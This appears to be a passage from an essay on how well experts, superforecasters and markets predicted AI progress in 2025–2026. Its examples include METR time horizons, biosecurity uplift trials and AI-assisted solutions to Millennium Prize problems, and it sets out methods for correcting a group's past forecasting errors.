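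METR has since added much longer tasks to its test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Most forecasting questions are about tasks that a computer can mark, because those are the easiest to score. Someone with an excellent record on such questions may know little about how soon AI will choose good research directions.

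In the Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders bet on one of the survey's questions. Early in the year, they gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months and only a 5% chance that it would be over seven.

### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's panellists expected slower progress than those traders. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. This stricter version of the measure requires a model to succeed four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

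On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 85% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months had happened in under three weeks.

The median expert's answer implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019. At one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The experts' forecast may not have been careless, since extending the long-run trend and ignoring the faster recent one gives the same answer. But the result depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

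The experts also expected progress to slow sharply. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028. Eight hours is only about one and a quarter doublings above the experts' median of 3.4 hours for 2026, so their two medians imply that each later doubling would take more than two years. Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but panellists could have compared their own two answers to see whether they implied such a slowdown.

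Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extended the trend from the years when time horizons were under 30 minutes would have had good reason to expect it to slow afterwards. It did not slow, which suggests that the models' underlying abilities were improving faster than before.

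Experts were even further off in an earlier LEAP round. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

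The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came on a section with only 15 problems, where a modest improvement can change the percentage dramatically. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was still too low, since 14% is about two problems.

The panel has revised its broader views more slowly. LEAP's members forecast how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the mid-2025 and spring 2026 answers of people who responded both times.

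| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. Most participants changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their old answer. Another 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level, so the averages don't show that many people became less impressed.

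### Forecasts about AI and biology

Forecasts about biology show why an error in predicting a test result may not carry over to practical use. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would reach various abilities. Most thought AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

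Before the result was known, the median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. An expert who kept to that answer would have had to raise their estimate fivefold within months. They could also have decided that the test was easier than they had thought, and so less alarming. Either response can be honest, but an expert who decides the test was easier only after seeing the result can easily protect an old opinion.

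A randomised trial of practical laboratory skill then surprised forecasters in the other direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

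| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI helped novices complete all three tasks. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but that is a guess. Their exact median prediction is also uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

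The trial also makes one outcome in the AI Digest survey less clear. Epoch AI concluded, partly because OpenAI had raised its risk rating, that respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological and similar threats. The rating and the trial's result could both be right, because the rating concerned newer models. But unlike the trial, which counted how many people succeeded, the rating is a company's judgement about danger.

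Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, 7% of the people with AI would succeed, which is close to the original result of 5.2%. They may have overcorrected for their earlier overestimate of AI, since models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

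### How far to correct for a group's past error

Some groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. How much to shift all their forecasts toward faster progress depends on how many separate surprises their record contains.

XPT's four AI results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. If they had been independent, and the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, the chance of all four happening would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. The results would then be overwhelming evidence of bias. If the results were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The superforecasters' record is fairly strong evidence that they expected too little progress, even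 if the four results count as one surprise, but the experts' record is much weaker evidence.

A forecaster can turn this into a rough correction. Suppose that n past errors have a typical correlation of ρ with one another, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. Together they carry about as much information as m independent errors:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

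Four errors with a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The forecaster then corrects for part of the average past error. If they think a lasting bias in the group is likely to be about as large as the ordinary scatter of its errors, that part is m/(m + 1), where m is the equivalent number of independent errors. This is 80% for four independent errors and about 54% for these four.

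Suppose the group's forecasts of time horizons have been one doubling too low on average, and it now predicts 10 hours. A full correction would give 20 hours, an 80% correction about 17, and a 54% correction about 14.5. The correlation of 0.8 and the expected size of the bias are both guesses, but even a rough calculation is better than choosing between no correction and a full one.

The errors also have to come from a fair sample, because someone who remembers only the famous misses will find a bias in any group. The lists should include forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred, such as *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote that forecast, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

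A correction should apply only to the kind of quantity that forecasters got wrong. The record supports raising superforecasters' and LEAP experts' forecasts of benchmark scores over the next year or two, but not forecasts of public concern about AI or of novices' success in a laboratory, which have been too high. Forecasting groups also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on XPT may be too large for a forecast from 2026, although LEAP's latest misses suggest that its panel had not yet fully adjusted.

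Nobody has scored a forecast of extinction, so forecasters have no past error to correct for in such estimates. They can, however, correct the part of an estimate that depends on the pace of AI. In the survey after XPT, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from 0.225% to 1%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' judgement on everything except speed could make the same adjustment. Going further, to the 6% that AI experts gave under the same assumption, would require a reason to think that superforecasters are also wrong about what AGI would do.

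## Case reports of forecasters applying outside data

Following one forecaster through one question can show where each piece of outside data enters the forecast and how much it changes the answer, which accuracy scores don't show. A single case can't establish whether a method works on average, because luck affects any one result. One of LEAP's questions is a good case because a superforecaster publicly explained his answers, and about a year later much of his reasoning could be checked against events.

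### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answer among 277 experts, surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

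The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of estimates were 95% or more and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

Many people with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years. People with high forecasts mostly ignored this record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They cited AI's recent gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Sceptics replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem.

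The record alone doesn't justify a very low number. If solutions arrive at an average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%. Over 15 years it is 45%. These figures count solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so a forecaster relying only on the record would have had to reduce them. The median expert's 20% and 60% were higher, so the typical expert must already have expected AI to speed up progress.

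### How Dan Mayland reached his answers

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, describes his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The interview took place after the survey but before anyone knew the outcome.

Mayland started with the wording. Under LEAP's definition, AI had "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. He thought people could still interpret this more or less generously, and allowed for some uncertainty.

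LEAP left the definition of "solved" to the Clay Mathematics Institute, so Mayland then read the institute's rules. Under its *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022), a journal or other qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A "yes" for 2027 therefore required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025 and the institute to approve it as soon as the two years were up. Mayland considered this almost impossible and answered 2%. The only precedent suggested an even longer wait, since the institute made its decision on the Poincaré proof seven years after publication.

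For the later dates, Mayland looked at the base rate, but he rejected a rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids and underlie one of the problems, date from 1822. P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation, dates from 1971. Mayland estimated that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average, which makes one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the next five years contain 30 problem-years, which gives about a 4% chance of a solution, compared with 18% at one solution in 25 years.

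Mayland's longer record is biased, however. The institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so every problem on its list was certain to have gone unsolved until then. Those years of failure show that the problems are hard, but counting them as ordinary trials makes the estimated rate of solution too low. Lists of famous conjectures can have the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it.

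Mayland was unsure how much AI's scores on mathematical tests mattered. He thought the FrontierMath benchmark's hardest questions were closer to the Millennium problems than Olympiad questions were, but the Millennium problems require deep thought over very long periods. He also tried not to rely on his own sense of how hard the problems were, because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

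Hassabis's statement influenced him most. The forecaster had to decide whether it was a serious forecast or publicity, and he doesn't say exactly how much he trusted it. Suppose he would have said 25% for 2030 without it. Moving to 40% would double the odds, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, which means he thought Hassabis was twice as likely to make the statement if a solution was coming as he was if it wasn't. That seems reasonable for a claim by someone who could see unpublished work but also had a company to promote.

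Finally, he did a premortem, considering why his forecast might turn out badly. He might have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI or believed too much of the hype. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress, because DeepMind was already using AI on such problems and the technology wouldn't get worse. Someone who reaches that conclusion should usually raise their forecast immediately, unless the less likely error would also be much larger. It isn't clear from the interview whether he did.

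| Date | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

Mayland was less optimistic than the median expert on another LEAP question, which asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and he assumed it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thought that regulations and manufacturing would limit the number of cars even if the software was ready. He based this forecast on a measured trend, although he had largely set aside the historical record in his other forecast.

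### Two solutions in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A few mathematicians had coordinated about 10,000 AI agents, which worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had apparently been settled.

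Press reports had identified Navier–Stokes as the problem Hassabis meant. His predicted year and a half ended in the summer of 2026, so he was off by only a couple of months, though a rival company announced the solution. Mayland's decision to take him seriously looks good in hindsight, but one success is little reason to trust the next prediction by the head of an AI company.

On 20 November, 14 months after LEAP's survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics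 library certified the proof the next day.

### The question as worded and the capability

AI has now done what LEAP asked about, but the answer for 2027 will almost certainly still be "no". The institute must wait two years after a qualifying outlet publishes a solution, so it can't recognise either one before the autumn of 2028.

The answer for 2030 is uncertain. Martin Bridson, the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The institute called the proof historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous and defended its unhurried process. If recognition takes seven years again, it will come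 in 2033.

The table shows the Brier scores that each answer would earn.

| Answer | Score for 2027 if "no" | Score for 2030 if "yes" | Score for 2030 if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland (2%, then 40%) | 0.0004 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert (10%, then 20%) | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

An expert who thought AI was hopeless at research mathematics and gave 2% for 2027 will get the same very good score as Mayland, who had read the rules. Someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem in 2026, but answered 90% without checking the rules, will get a very bad score of 0.81. The 2027 scores will therefore be a very weak measure of who understood AI.

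The 2030 forecasts are also hard to interpret because each combines two probabilities. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI helps solve a problem in time, and a 50% chance that the institute then recognises the solution by 2030. Another gives 50% and 80% respectively. Both forecast 40%, although they disagree a good deal about AI. Anyone using such forecasts to correct their own view of AI progress needs the two probabilities separately. LEAP asked only for the combined number, and some low forecasts came from doubts about AI while others came from the prize rules.

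### When the process behind a base rate changes

The Clay Institute's seven problems are too few to show whether mathematics as a whole has sped up. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, so the new pace is 16 times as fast.

Luck can't plausibly explain such a jump. It happened partly because solving a problem no longer takes years of an expert's time. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000. The old record shows how often human mathematicians succeeded and contains almost no attempts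 by capable AI. A forecaster who used it for a question about AI was assuming that AI would succeed about as often as people had.

If forecasters in 2025 had known that the pace would increase sixteenfold, they could have multiplied the base rate by 16. The expected number of solutions would have risen from one to 16 every 25 years, and the chance of at least one in five years from 18% to 96%. But nobody had measured such an increase. Even in August 2026, weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that this was hard to measure.

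METR's crude measure was the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists, such as the Millennium problems. Using a list made before the AI results prevents anyone from choosing problems because AI happened to solve them. Counting the failures also matters, because someone who reads only the announcements could easily imagine that AI now solves most of the problems it attempts. OpenAI classed 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it had tried.

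Several sceptics in LEAP's survey argued that the old record still applied because current AI could combine known techniques but not invent new concepts. The record of human attempts could neither support nor refute that claim about how AI works. Before using a base rate, a forecaster can ask what produced the past cases and whether the same thing will produce the next one.

Decades without an AI catastrophe are poor evidence about much stronger systems, because for most of that time AI systems were too weak to cause one. This makes the record a weaker reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

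### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Most forecasts of the Riemann proof were wrong by much more than two years, so the two-year rule can't excuse them. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus put the solution in December 2059, according to a forecast listed beside isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The later figures below come from thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

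| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, a leading mathematician | "Maybe 2050" |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | About 2035 |

The Metaculus date moved about 24 years closer in one year and was still nine years too late. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction may be correcting too little each time. The figures exaggerate this somewhat, because they may come from more than one question and, as thezvi notes, many people on Metaculus don't update their forecasts.

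AI didn't do better at predicting its own success. thezvi describes Claude giving a 0.05% chance that an effort like Alpöge's would work within 40 days, and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude afterwards listed several mistakes, the biggest of which was not treating the question itself as evidence, since someone might be asking because the proof already existed. A very low base rate for famous proofs can mislead a forecaster who ignores why the question was asked.

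A few people did expect the proof. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. The loss doesn't show that Litt judged badly, because at even odds his side was worth taking if he thought the chance of a proof was below 50%, and many well-informed people would have said 5% or less. Another person published a story in July 2026 that dated the proof to 21 November, one day after Alpöge's release. The story also has someone overturning basic theorems of logic the following February, so the date is hard to count as a careful forecast.

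### Correcting after a surprise, and before one

People can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, prediction markets raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. That move would be justified only if the news were more than 19 times as likely when P versus NP was going to be resolved by then as when it wasn't. thezvi called it an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. The proof showed that AI could solve one extremely hard problem, but P versus NP may need quite different ideas.

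In December 2024, Yudkowsky had suggested a way to avoid such lurches. He asked people to imagine how they would feel on hearing that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. If they expected to hear that news eventually, he argued, they should react now instead of acting surprised later. thezvi replied that the date matters too, so people should undo some of the shock as the expected date moves further away and feel it again if the date suddenly moves closer.

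Forecasters can prepare for surprises by recording probabilities in advance, as Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky did in February 2022. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which both men and the XPT participants had thought unlikely.

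Yudkowsky's probability was about twice as high, so the result was about twice as likely if his view was right. Christiano had agreed in advance to give him one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. An observer who had trusted Christiano's judgement over Yudkowsky's by four to one should now trust it by two to one. It would take more than one further result like this for that observer to favour Yudkowsky's judgement.

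Christiano also wrote that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Other forecasters could also write down such updates in advance, which makes a surprise harder to explain away afterwards.
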